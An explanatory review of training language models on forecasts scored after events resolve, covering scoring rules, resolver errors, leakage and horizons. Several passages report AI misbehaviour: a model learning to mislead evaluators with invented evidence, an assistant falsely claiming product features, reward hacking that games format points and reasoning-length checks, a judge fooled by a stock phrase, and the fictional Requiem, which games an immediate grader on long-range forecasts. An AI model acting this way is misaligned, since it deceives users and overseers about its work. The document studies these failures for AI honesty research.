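# Training AI on forecasts scored after the event: does it make models honest about what nobody can yet check?

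## What delayed verification is and what it is meant to achieve

Delayed verification is a way of training an AI model on questions whose answers it cannot yet look up. The model gives an answer, the outcome becomes known days or months later, and the training process then scores the answer against that outcome. The answers are usually forecasts of public events. Most people who work on the method want better forecasters. It also interests researchers who worry about honesty in AI systems, because the score does not depend on anyone's ability to judge the answer when the model gives it.

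The standard approach does depend on that ability. Developers commonly train chat models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the chat model learns to write answers with a high predicted rating. This rewards answers that the overseers approve of, where "overseers" means the people who judge the answers or the tools they use to do it. If overseers approve true and false answers to some kind of question equally often, training on their approval cannot favour the true ones. It will still favour whatever raises the rating, such as fluency or a confident tone.

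In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to answer two-option questions about long passages and argue for its choice, then gave human evaluators three minutes to decide which option was right. After RLHF, the evaluators approved the model's answers more often, by 6 to 9 percentage points depending on the reward, while the share of correct answers barely changed. In one setup, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41% to 65%, and their overall error rate reached 58.5%, worse than random guessing. The model had learned to cherry-pick or invent supporting evidence, although the researchers had used an ordinary training recipe and had not asked it to do so.

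Judging an AI's advice after its consequences are known can improve training. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained a shopping assistant that could see a table of product features hidden from the customer. When the customer rated the conversation immediately, satisfaction rose during training while the actual value of the purchases fell below that of buying nothing. In one case the assistant claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. When the customer gave the rating after learning how the purchase turned out, satisfaction and value rose together. In the training runs a language model played the customer and also generated the outcomes, so the result is evidence about the timing of the judgement but little evidence about the effect of using real outcomes, as delayed verification does.

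### One forecast, from question to score

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline that turns news articles into forecasting questions. One sample question asks whom Ukraine's parliament will confirm as prime minister by 17 July 2025. A language model wrote the question from a *Guardian* live blog of that day, along with a line of background (parliament has scheduled a vote), the answer (Yulia Svyrydenko) and the resolution criteria, which specify the source that settles the question, the date and the form of the answer. A question "resolves", or reaches resolution, when its answer becomes publicly settled. The resolver is the person, source or program that decides how the question came out. Here the resolver is parliament's announcement, as the article reported it, and another language model checks whether the name the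 forecaster gave matches the recorded answer.

The forecasting model receives the question and some news published at least a month before the resolution date. It reasons, then gives a name and a probability *p* that the name is right. A right name scores 1 − (1 − *p*)² and a wrong one scores −*p*². "Svyrydenko, 60%" would therefore have scored 0.84, and any other name at 60% would have scored −0.36. A model with no plausible answer can state 0% and score 0.

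Nobody had to wait for the vote. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date its training text ends, so trainers can ask it to forecast a later event whose outcome they can already look up. Backtesting means asking a model about settled events as if it were still an earlier date. Chandak and colleagues use it because waiting for live events is too slow for training, and nearly all the work on delayed verification does the same. Backtesting requires guarding against leakage, which is any route by which information about the outcome reaches the model before it answers.

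The part of the delay that remains is a gap in information, and *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) builds its method around it. The predictor, which is the model in training, reads only text dated before the forecast. The resolver, a separate language model, reads later news and decides what happened without seeing the forecast. The predictor therefore can't sway the resolver with a persuasive argument, a safeguard the three-minute evaluators lacked.

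### Honesty, accuracy and calibration

A high score on the Ukrainian question would show that the model was accurate, which is different from being honest. Honesty means reporting what one believes, whether or not the belief is correct.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, measured honesty and accuracy separately. They raised a fact in a setting that gave the model a reason to say something false, then asked about the same fact several times in neutral terms and took a consistent answer as the model's belief. They counted a statement that contradicted the belief as a lie, and a belief that contradicted the facts as an inaccuracy. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) and less honest (−0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are out of date, but the result still shows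 that a measure of accuracy cannot be used as a measure of honesty, or the reverse.

A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so about 70% of the things it puts at 70% come about. A model can be calibrated without being honest, though the two are easily confused. Suppose a model forecasts rain in a town where it rains on half of all days. It has good data, and each morning it believes the chance of rain is either 90% or 10%. These beliefs are accurate, since rain follows nine times in ten in the first case and one time in ten in the second. But the model says 50% every day. Its forecasts are perfectly calibrated, because it rains on half of those days, yet it never reports what it believes. The more familiar case is a model that is honest but wrong, such as one that believes Sydney is the capital of Australia and says so, or one that sincerely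 puts 90% on events that happen 60% of the time.

### Why the honest number scores best

Training on outcomes has no access to beliefs. It compares a report with an event, and any pull towards honesty has to come from the way it turns that comparison into a score. A proper scoring rule is a way of scoring probabilities under which stating one's real probability gives the best expected score. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, state the strict version. Write *S*(*p*, *Y*) for the score of a report *p* when the outcome is *Y*, with higher scores better, and *b* for the real probability. The rule is strictly proper if, averaging over outcomes that follow *b*,

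E[*S*(*b*, *Y*)] ≥ E[*S*(*p*, *Y*)], with equality only when *p* = *b*.

The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better, and a constant 50% earns 0.25 whatever happens. Take a model that really believes 70%:

| Stated probability | Penalty if it happens | Penalty if it does not | Average, at a belief of 70% |
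|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

If a forecaster believes an event has probability *b* and reports *p*, its average penalty is *b*(1 − *b*) + (*p* − *b*)². The first term reflects the forecaster's own uncertainty and does not depend on the report. The second is the added penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when the report equals the belief. If the penalty were the plain gap between report and outcome, not its square, a model that believed 70% would average 0.42 by saying 70% and 0.30 by saying 100%, so it would do best to claim certainty. The Brier score also penalizes the rain forecaster for hiding what it believes. Saying 50% every day gives it a penalty of 0.25, and reporting its real beliefs would have given it an average of 0.09.

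### What has to hold

The arithmetic leads to honest reports only under four assumptions.

The resolver has to record the outcome correctly. Turtel and colleagues discard events that their resolver cannot settle with high confidence and treat the remaining errors as noise. They argue that the forecasting model cannot exploit the resolver, because the resolver does not see the forecasts. That seems fair for scattered mistakes. Consistent errors in one direction on a recognisable kind of question would be worse, since the model could learn to predict them.

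The model must not have seen the outcome. If it has, reporting certainty is honest and also scores best, so the training teaches recall. Ye and colleagues explicitly assume no such leakage in their proof that training on scores favours the right probabilities.

The model's forecast must not change the outcome. Arun's *Recursive forecasting*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives the example of a public election forecast that changes how people vote. A model could then score well by announcing a result that comes true because of the announcement.

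Finally, the score has to influence the model's behaviour. A proper scoring rule determines which report has the best expected score, but it doesn't ensure that the model will give that report. In ordinary training, this influence need only mean that rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent. Arun adds that a model that deliberately pursues reward must also believe that the promised scoring will take place. If it expects someone to grade its answer on the spot, it has reason to write for that grader.

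### Turning outcomes into training

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an answer and receives a numerical reward, and training makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely. It has worked especially well in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer at once. Reinforcement learning from outcomes applies the same method to forecasts, with a scoring rule as the reward. In an early example, *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), a 14-billion-parameter model gave one probability per question and received the negative of its Brier score as its reward. Turtel and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, which is also a proper scoring rule. Nobody grades the reasoning in either case. Xu and colleagues (2026) call such rewards sparse and delayed in their survey of the field, *LLM-based Agents for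 Forecasting and Prediction*. The rewards also depend partly on luck, because a sensible 70% forecast will score badly three times in ten.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the training method in most of this work, samples several answers to one question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The average serves as a baseline for that particular question, as *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) explains, so a hard question does not count against every answer to it. Suppose a model's four samples are 40%, 60%, 70% and 90%, and the event happens. Under the Brier score the rewards are −0.36, −0.16, −0.09 and −0.01, with a mean of −0.155. The 90% answer stands 0.145 above the mean, and the training strengthens the reasoning that led to it. Had the event not happened, the same answer would have stood 0.355 below the mean and the 40% answer would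 have gained most. A single question therefore always pushes towards an extreme. Over many such questions, 70% of which come out "yes", the average advantage is +0.035 for the 70% answer, +0.025 for 60%, −0.005 for 90% and −0.055 for 40%, and the right number wins. (The original version of GRPO also divides by the spread of the group's rewards, a step that Bereket and Leskovec, in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), identify as a source of bias and that forecasting researchers now usually drop.)

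The 70% in that last calculation is how often such events happen, which may differ from what the model believes. If the model sincerely says 90% about events that happen 60% of the time, training will push its reports towards 60%. The model can come to believe 60%, or it can learn to report 60% while still believing 90%, and it earns the same scores either way.

### Two claims to keep apart

There is now good evidence that such training improves forecasts. Turtel and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 5,120 resolved questions and tested it on 293 others that people had written for the forecasting platform Metaculus. Its Brier score improved from 0.247, about what a constant 50% would get, to 0.179, and its calibration error roughly halved. A model from the same family with seven times as many parameters scored 0.211. The forecasting company Mantic trained the open model gpt-oss-120b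 on about 10,000 questions of the form "Will this happen before that date?", as it describes in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a March 2026 guest post for Thinking Machines. On a scale where constant 50% forecasts earn 0 and perfect foresight earns 100, the model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general models in the comparison. Ye and colleagues trained a model both to search the news and to forecast, and its top choice was right for 50.5% of events, up from 41.6%.

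The other claim is that the training makes a model honest on questions nobody will score. Some of these can never be scored, such as how a war would have gone had a ceasefire held, or whether a philosophical argument is sound. The forum post *we should be scaling rl on forecasting* (2026) comes close to making this claim. It argues that training on approval gives no signal for what is "actually true" and that forecasting could supply one, for instance by asking the model to predict the future consensus. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* is more guarded. It counts forecasting accuracy among the things that are relatively easy to check, and whether a conceptual clarification really clarifies or merely satisfies among the hard ones. All the gains in the previous paragraph are on things that are relatively easy to check. Getting a model to report what it knows about facts the questioner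 cannot observe is a separate problem, which Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) treat formally in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*.

Arun's post tells a fictional story about a model for which the first claim holds and the second fails. In 2032, the model, called Requiem, makes superb forecasts up to a month ahead. In training, its forecasts over that range were scored against real outcomes, while a reward model graded its answers to longer-range questions immediately. Asked in August about an election in November, Requiem writes something more polished than its usual dry, hedged forecasts. Events soon diverge from it, even on intermediate points that Requiem's short-range record suggests it could have got right. A developer who looked only at its one-month scores would have had no warning.

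## Choosing claims that time will settle

Delayed verification can use forecasts of world events, predictions about the results of unfinished studies, and claims about facts that are already fixed but that nobody has yet measured or published.

### What can be checked later

A typical question about a world event is whether the US Food and Drug Administration would approve the eye drug reproxalap by the end of 2025. It comes from a set that Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues built at the forecasting company FutureSearch and described in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026). The agency's decision settles the question, and an AI resolver looks it up. Events like this are easy to score because the answer is public on a known date and many outlets report it.

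Research results take more work to turn into scored questions. Economists often register the design of a trial publicly before they have results. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, had language models turn such registrations into questions about the size of each effect, without showing them the finished papers. A program then had to find the number in each paper that answered the question. Most of the 14,103 questions the models drafted for 39 papers had no unique match in the published results, and 1,459 reached the final analysis. On the 862 newest questions, GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, against 0.082 for guessing the average effect in the other papers. Vivalt did not train any models, but registrations could supply training questions in the same way.

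Replications are scarcer. The Center for Open Science (COS) ran a public competition to predict whether published claims would hold up in new data, and replication teams recorded the answers. According to COS's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*, none of the ten teams in the first round beat a constant 50% forecast on Brier score, all fifteen did in the second, and eight of fifteen did in the third. The three rounds scored 303 claims in total, far too few for most training runs.

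Some questions that look like forecasts are about the present. Bosse and colleagues' set includes one on whether coal would supply at least 16% of US electricity in October 2025. When models answered it in late October, power stations had already generated most of that month's electricity, but the US Energy Information Administration had not yet published its official report.

Audits can also reveal present facts, such as whether reanalysing a study's original data recovers the published finding. The reanalyst records the answer, which can depend on who does the reanalysis. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) compared a language model with human reanalysts on the same set of studies. The model reached the original conclusion in 95% of them and the humans in 83%. The model recovered the effect size within a narrow tolerance in 40%, and the humans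 in 28%. A question about reproducibility therefore has to specify in advance who will do the audit and what counts as success. The contents of sealed government files and quantities that only a better telescope could measure are also present facts that may be revealed later. The archive or observatory would record the answer, but the wait could last decades.

Questions about latent facts deserve more attention than they get. The model may know or infer these facts, but the person asking cannot observe them, and this is where overseers most need the model to be honest.

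### Predicting which research idea will work

Public leaderboards in machine learning record which method scored higher on which test. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, used these records to train small models to pick the better of two research ideas. They took 1,918 leaderboards for language tasks from the site Papers with Code and had a language model describe each method without its name, year or results. They then formed 11,488 pairs, each matching two methods from the same leaderboard, and kept 869 pairs for testing.

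A model got credit for a pair only if it picked the right idea both times, with the ideas shown in each order, so random guessing would earn 25%. The open model Qwen3-8B scored 20% before training and 77% after training directly on the correct labels. GPT-5, with no special training, scored 61%. Versions of Qwen3-8B trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering scored between 69% and 73%.

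Outside language tasks, the trained models had almost no advantage over GPT-5. On 705 pairs from fields such as speech synthesis and molecular property prediction, the directly trained model scored 46%, level with GPT-5, and the best reinforcement-learning version scored 49%. That version scored 67% on 1,750 pairs that another research group had assembled. All of these experiments had been run before the models made their predictions, and the main test pairs come from the same years as the training pairs, so some of the 77% may reflect what the model had already read. To reduce this problem, Mule and colleagues limited the pairs from other fields to papers from 2024 onwards. Those pairs also include some with closer results, so the drop has more than one possible cause.

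The reinforcement-learning runs also produced reward hacking, in which a model collects reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. A right pick earned 3 points and a wrong one lost 3, with up to one more point for laying out reasoning and answer in the required format. Partway through training, one model stopped writing any reasoning but still collected the format points. When the researchers penalized responses shorter than 600 characters, it repeated three or four sentences and then gave its pick. Its accuracy was still the highest of the reinforcement-learning runs. Another version gave superficial reasons, such as that one idea was "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates. Training first on explanations taken from the papers kept the reasoning coherent in one version, but not in all. Scoring the outcome rewarded the model for picking correctly but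 not for giving its real reasons.

### From news articles to questions

News can supply far more questions than leaderboards or trials. Chandak and colleagues built their training set, OpenForesight, from 248,321 English-language articles dated June 2023 to April 2025. The articles came from five outlets, and *Forbes* and the *Hindustan Times* published about three quarters of them.

The model DeepSeek-v3 drafted three questions per article. Its instructions were to write each question in the future tense, ask about a key piece of information, and choose an answer of at most three words that the article states outright. A second model, Llama-4-Maverick, checked the drafts, chose among them and rewrote those that gave away the answer. Simple filters then screened the questions further.

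| Step | Questions left | Questions cut | Reason for the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 744,963 | | |
| Validity check | 295,274 | 449,689 | Most often, the article did not clearly establish the stated answer |
| Best question per article | 157,260 | 138,014 | Keeps the set varied and favours clear, widely relevant questions |
| Leakage check | 150,500 | 6,760 | The text still revealed the answer after rewriting |
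| Answer type | 62,279 | 88,221 | The answer was a number |
| Date | 52,183 | 10,096 | The event came before 2024 |

Chandak and colleagues chose the date filter to suit the models they wanted to train, which usually treat 2024 as the future. The final set holds 7% of the draft questions. A news story could settle each of them cleanly, so they are an unusual sample of what people want to know. The set cost about $2,200 to make, or four cents per question.

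Qwen3-8B improved more from training on 10,000 fully filtered questions than from training on 30,000 filtered only for leakage. Training on unfiltered questions made it worse.

The remaining questions still have flaws. A larger model that could read the source article answered 95% of them correctly, which confirms that the articles contain the answers, but some answers may already have been known on the date the question assumes. News outlets sometimes report an event late, and the pipeline then dates the event too late as well. For their test set, Chandak and colleagues used a model with web search to find when each event had become known. Only about 70% of the pipeline's dates fell within a month of the date the search found. They did not repeat this check on the training set because of the cost.

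Some questions ask about announced plans. One question in the training set, drawn from an article published no later than April 2025, asks which country will host the COP30 climate summit in November 2025. A model can answer "Brazil" if it knows the schedule. When Chandak and colleagues reviewed their test questions by hand, they rejected those whose article reported only a plan. That review and earlier automatic checks cut the test set from 1,000 questions to 302.

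### Questions from prediction markets

The main alternative is to take questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, where people bet on or forecast future events. People write these questions with care, and the platform records the outcome. The crowd's forecast also serves as a baseline.

Resolved questions from prediction markets are scarce. Ye and colleagues trained on 1,028 events from the market Polymarket, and made 3,965 tasks from them by asking about each event on several dates. When Chandak and colleagues wanted 20,000 well-traded questions from the platform Manifold, they had to go back five years. A small set can still be useful, though. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) built its training environment from just over 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions, which was enough for a small model to roughly match Claude Opus 4.5 (0.254 against 0.256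 on a variant of the Brier score, over 265 questions).

Most market questions also have a yes-or-no answer, so a model that reasons badly still has a good chance of picking the right side and having its reasoning reinforced. Each platform's questions lean towards certain topics. Chandak and colleagues list US politics on all of them, cryptocurrency prices on Polymarket, technology on Metaculus, users' personal lives on Manifold and sport on Kalshi. News-based questions are skewed too. About 65% of the answers in OpenForesight are names of people or places.

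### How often automatic resolution errs

Chandak and colleagues wrote each question from an article that already contained the answer. Bosse and colleagues wrote their questions before anyone knew the answers, so they had to find out later what had happened.

The team began with 2,500 texts, mostly news articles, plus revenue forecasts for 500 large companies. AI agents with web access drafted 14,073 questions from this material. Other agents rated each draft, and the team kept only questions with the top rating for quality, lack of ambiguity and the likelihood that an agent could resolve them. Removing duplicates left 1,499 questions. The team wrote them around the end of September 2025, set them to resolve between mid-October and the end of December, and determined the answers in January 2026.

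Three agents running Gemini 3 Pro searched the web for each question's outcome. They disagreed on 131 questions, which an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 then decided. The system resolved 436 questions as "yes" and 1,058 as "no", and annulled five because they had no valid answer.

An expert forecaster resolved a random sample of 100 questions by hand. The automatic system had got four of them wrong, with one false "yes", one false "no" and two questions that it should have annulled. The team therefore estimates an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. The expert averaged 13 minutes per question, so checking the full set would have taken about 325 hours.

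Bosse and colleagues also estimate that about 4% of their automatically generated questions needed annulling, compared with a historical rate of 8% on Metaculus. Three annulments in a sample of 100 are too few to establish that the automatic questions are better. Outside forecasters rated 149 of the automatic questions and judged 8% ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

The errors are likely to cluster around databases that require filling in a form and obscure events that the press would not cover, because agents struggle with both. One question asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list. The Gemini agents got it wrong because they took a lack of search results as a sign that nothing had happened. They also tended to take search snippets at face value, and on their own they would not have annulled any questions.

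A stricter resolver can leave doubtful cases unscored. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a live training environment that ties each question to a named source and a resolver written for that source. A question goes unscored if the source has published no valid outcome or if the system cannot reliably match the outcome to the question.

### What a wrong resolution teaches

Most research on faulty rewards comes from mathematics and programming, where a checker passes or fails each answer. Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. Random errors mostly slow learning. In one study, a model trained with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions still scored 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% with clean rewards, although another model collapsed at 30%. Errors that a model can learn to trigger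 are far more damaging. When a checker wrongly passed answers containing the word "python", the share of correct answers fell from 86% to 0.6%.

For probability forecasts, even random errors change what the model learns to report. Suppose a resolver records "yes" for a share *α* of the events that did not happen, and "no" for a share *β* of those that did. If an event has probability *b*, the chance that the record will read "yes" is

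*α* + (1 − *α* − *β*)*b*.

A proper scoring rule rewards the model for reporting this number instead of *b*. If both error rates are 5%, the best report for a 70% event is 68%, and for a 99% event it is 94%. That is a small distortion. But if the resolver misses a fifth of the real events of some obscure type and makes no other errors, a model that believes 70% scores best by saying 56%. It then has an incentive to predict the record and not the event, so the training rewards a report that differs from its belief. (The factor in brackets also appears in the research on pass-or-fail rewards. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that noise mainly slows learning while this factor is positive, and Gupta and Joshi report that learning runs in the wrong direction once it turns negative.)

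In the FutureSearch sample, only two of 100 questions were resolved wrongly, one as "yes" and one as "no", so the average distortion would be slight. The risk of distortion is greater for questions about sanctions lists and similar records, where a resolver's errors may mostly favour "no".

With open answers, a model may also learn to fool the program that checks them. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which 94% of outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the language model acting as judge wrongly approved. Chandak and colleagues used a matcher with a narrower task, comparing a short answer with a known one, and their manual checks agreed with it in over 95% of cases. They also used different matchers for training and testing, so that a trick learned against one would be less likely to raise the test score.

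### Choosing the format and the range

Yes-or-no questions don't need the matcher, and any proper scoring rule applies to them directly. Open questions are harder to get right by luck, and they require the model to generate the possible answers itself, which matters when nobody has listed the important outcome.

Chandak and colleagues compared the two formats using 20,000 training questions in each case. Training on open questions raised accuracy on other open questions from 19.3% to 22.4%, but did not improve forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Training on yes-or-no questions improved the Metaculus forecasts but had almost no effect on the open ones. An even mixture helped with both, so it looks like the safest choice for training. The results also give reason to doubt how well the gains transfer, since a change of format alone blocked most of the benefit.

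The other choice is between a broad range of questions and clean resolution. Chandak and colleagues' results kept improving as they added questions, and breadth also brings in subjects where models need practice. In *SciPredict* (2026), frontier models predicted the results of natural-science experiments with 14% to 26% accuracy, close to human experts' roughly 20%. Unlike the experts, the models could not tell which questions they were likely to get right. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on questions they judged infeasible to predict to about 80% on those they judged feasible.

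Resolving questions accurately matters most when errors run in one direction, because adding more questions of the same type does not average them out. A designer can accept some random error in a large training set and still insist on a small, hand-checked test set, as Chandak and colleagues did. If a resolver tends to get certain questions wrong in a predictable way, leaving them unscored is probably better than training on the wrong answers.

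## Training when the answer arrives late

In mathematics or programming, a model can receive its reward seconds after it answers, but a forecast of an event six months away can't be scored against the outcome for six months. This time between a forecast and its resolution is called the horizon. Trainers can wait for live questions to resolve, ask about past events that happened after the model's knowledge cutoff, or compare the forecast with something available before the outcome.

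### Waiting for live questions

The live environment *FutureWorld* keeps the wait to one day. At 20:00 each day, it issues 500 questions due to resolve the next day, such as whether the high temperature in Dallas on 18 April will fall between 84 and 85°F. The model searches the web and gives a probability, and the system stores the whole attempt, including the searches and reasoning. At 20:30 the next day, the system looks up the outcomes, rewards each stored attempt based on its Brier score, and updates the model. Over eight days of training, three open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters generally improved from day to day in accuracy, Brier score and calibration on a common set of 500 questions.

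The big advantage of live questions is that their answers can hardly leak, because nobody knows them yet. But on average 36% of the questions had no retrievable answer at the scheduled time, because the source had not yet published one or the event had been delayed or cancelled. At that rate, eight days yield about 2,600 scored questions. Dropping the rest wastes work and may also bias the training towards events that happen on time.

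Another problem with longer waits is that the model keeps changing before its forecasts are scored. On *FutureWorld*'s schedule, a model is typically updated once between making a forecast and learning from it. With daily updates and six-month questions, it would be updated about 180 times. GRPO can allow for small differences between the old model and the current one. It weights each piece of text by how much more likely the current model is to write it than the old model was, but it limits the effect of that ratio, to a range of 0.8 to 1.2 in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. The model therefore learns little from text it would no longer write. *FutureWorld* leaves longer delays to future work.

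### Replaying the recent past

Replay avoids the wait by backtesting. The clearest case is *Future-as-Label*, in which Turtel and colleagues start from an archive of English-language news and exclude every article with a missing or ambiguous publication time. They choose a date, cut the archive off at that date, and generate a yes-or-no question about an event that should resolve later. The question generator has access only to the articles before the cutoff, so it does not have the answer either.

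The predictor is Qwen3-32B. The resolver is Gemini 2.5 Flash, which sets the resolution date to the date of the earliest source that supports the outcome. Training never changes the resolver.

For each question the predictor writes four separate lines of reasoning for GRPO to compare, each ending in a probability *p* between 0.1% and 99.9%. With *y* equal to 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, the reward is the log score:

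*y* ln(*p*) + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*).

A forecast of 70% scores −0.36 if the event happens and −1.20 if it does not. When the event does not happen, a forecast of 99.9% scores −6.9 and a forecast of 100% would score minus infinity, so the limits on *p* are necessary.

The 5,120 training questions have forecast dates from 1 July 2024 to 30 January 2025 and horizons from days to several weeks. Both test sets, 500 questions from the same generator and the 293 Metaculus questions, begin on 1 February 2025. The calibration error in the table comes from sorting forecasts into ten bins by stated probability and averaging the gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

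| Model | Brier score, Metaculus | Calibration error, Metaculus | Brier score, generated questions | Calibration error, generated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| Qwen3-32B, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |

Asking the untrained model seven times and taking the median barely helped, so the improvement from training does not come from averaging out random variation. Some of it probably comes from stating less extreme probabilities rather than from predicting events better. Before training, the model's average log score on the Metaculus questions was −0.721, worse than the −0.693 it would have received by always saying 50%. Turtel and colleagues do not separate the effect of less extreme probabilities from that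 of better prediction. They also do not break the results down by how far ahead the forecasts were made, so the gain could be much larger at three days than at three weeks.

In Ye and colleagues' replay environment, the model forecasts each event on several dates, and the final outcome determines the reward for every forecast. They compared this with training on a single date per event. On a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, the extra dates improved forecasts made in the last three days before settlement by 0.017, those made one to two weeks before by 0.051, and those made more than two weeks before by 0.072. Practice from earlier dates seems to help most with the longer-range forecasts.

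During replay, repeated passes over the same questions led the 14-billion-parameter model in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* to memorise outcomes, so it was trained on each question only once, in date order. Turtel and colleagues' 160 batches of 32 questions also amount to exactly one pass. Date order may matter less, since Chandak and colleagues found no notable difference between it and a random shuffle.

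### How far replay can reach

Replay can only use events that have already resolved, which limits the forecast horizon. Suppose a model is trained nine months after its knowledge cutoff, and the trainers spread their forecast dates evenly over those nine months. They can score a one-month question only if its forecast date falls in the first eight months, so they can use 89% of such questions. For six-month questions, the forecast date must fall in the first three months, so they can use 33%. With a window of *W* months and a horizon of *h* months, the usable share is 1 − *h*/*W*, and it is zero once *h* reaches *W*.

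| Horizon | 3-month window | 9-month window | 18-month window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 67% | 89% | 94% |
| 3 months | 0% | 67% | 83% |
| 6 months | 0% | 33% | 67% |
| 12 months | 0% | 0% | 33% |

These shares overstate how much long-range practice is available. In the nine-month case, all the usable six-month questions start within the same three months, so their outcomes depend on many of the same developments. An unexpected war or recession in that period would affect hundreds of answers at once. A model would learn much less from a thousand such questions than from a thousand drawn from different decades.

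A reader of Arun's post on the forum LessWrong suggested using an old collection of training text, ending around 2022, to get a window of several years for scoring forecasts. Four years would be enough to score three quarters of one-year questions, but the trainers would have to use a model trained on nothing more recent than that text. They could supply news up to each forecast date, but the model would still lack a current model's background knowledge.

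The window for usable questions also restarts with every new model. Once a model's training text covers the period in which a set of questions resolved, the model may already have learned the answers. Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, notes that fixed sets of questions soon become irrelevant for this reason. Ye and colleagues, for example, trained GLM-4.5-Air, released on 28 July 2025, on forecast dates from August 2025 to February 2026. By the time they published in October 2026, the model was more than a year old. A newer model with a cutoff at the end of November 2025 could safely be trained on only the last three of those seven months, and one with a cutoff in March 2026 on none of them.

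Developers can easily replace the questions, but they are limited by how much time has passed since the model's training cutoff. If they want to release a model soon after collecting its training text, that window is short, so the newest models get the least practice at long-range forecasts.

### Rewards from prices and judges

Market prices are available long before outcomes. Levy took the 512 most heavily traded yes-or-no questions on Polymarket, gave small models a summary of the relevant news, and rewarded them for matching the current price. After training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters matched market prices more closely than the much larger Claude Sonnet 3.5. This comparison does not measure how accurately either model predicted events.

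Levy argues for prices because single outcomes are noisy. To test how much this matters, Levy trained a model on school arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75. In one version, the reward compared the model's answer with the correct number. In another, it compared the model's answer with a random draw. If the correct number was 70, the draw was 100 with a 70% chance and 0 otherwise. Of two runs of the noisy version with different draws, one learned nearly as well as with exact answers, and the other hardly better than a model rewarded only for formatting.

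The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* describes choosing prices over outcomes as trading variance for bias. An outcome is authoritative but partly luck, while a price is steadier but includes the traders' mistakes. Bias is the more serious problem for honesty, because the model can score higher by predicting the market price than by reporting what it believes. If the market is at 70% and the model has good reason to believe 90%, its best report under Levy's reward is 70%.

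Another early reward comes from a judge that grades the forecaster's research. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a model works in stages and records its evidence, current probabilities and next steps after each one. A second language model, which doesn't know the outcome, grades each stage from 0 to 1 on points such as whether the evidence is reliable and whether it supports the stated probability. It gives −1 for invented facts and other serious faults.

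On 126 Polymarket questions, the 35-billion-parameter model's Brier score fell from 0.221 to 0.147, while the market scored 0.134. Most of the improvement came from working in stages and imitating sample transcripts, which brought the score to 0.162. Reinforcement learning from the judge's grades then lowered it to 0.147 with one algorithm but only to 0.160 with GRPO. Reinforcement learning helped more on 229 questions from another benchmark, ForecastBench, where it lowered the score from 0.192 to 0.151 with the first algorithm and to 0.176 with GRPO.

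Chai and colleagues prefer a judge partly because outcomes do not expose bad reasoning. In 150 attempts at 30 live questions, forecasts with identifiable errors in the reasoning picked the right side about as often as those without. This is a fair criticism of outcome rewards, but if the faults a judge can recognise rarely change the result, correcting them may not help much. Using a judge to grade answers before the outcome also brings back the dependence on overseers that delayed verification is meant to avoid.

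### A model that works only for quick rewards

The difficulties so far have been practical, because the reward comes late or trainers have to find a substitute for it. Arun's April 2026 post for Redwood Research uses a story about Requiem to illustrate a different problem, in which a model could forecast well at long range but has no incentive to do so.

By October, Requiem's users have seen it give polished but poor forecasts on several long-range questions, not only on the November election. The errors do not look like those of a model at the limit of its ability. Its developers had checked only its short-range forecasts against real outcomes, so Requiem had learned to be accurate on those and to sound impressive on long-range questions, where that was rewarded instead.

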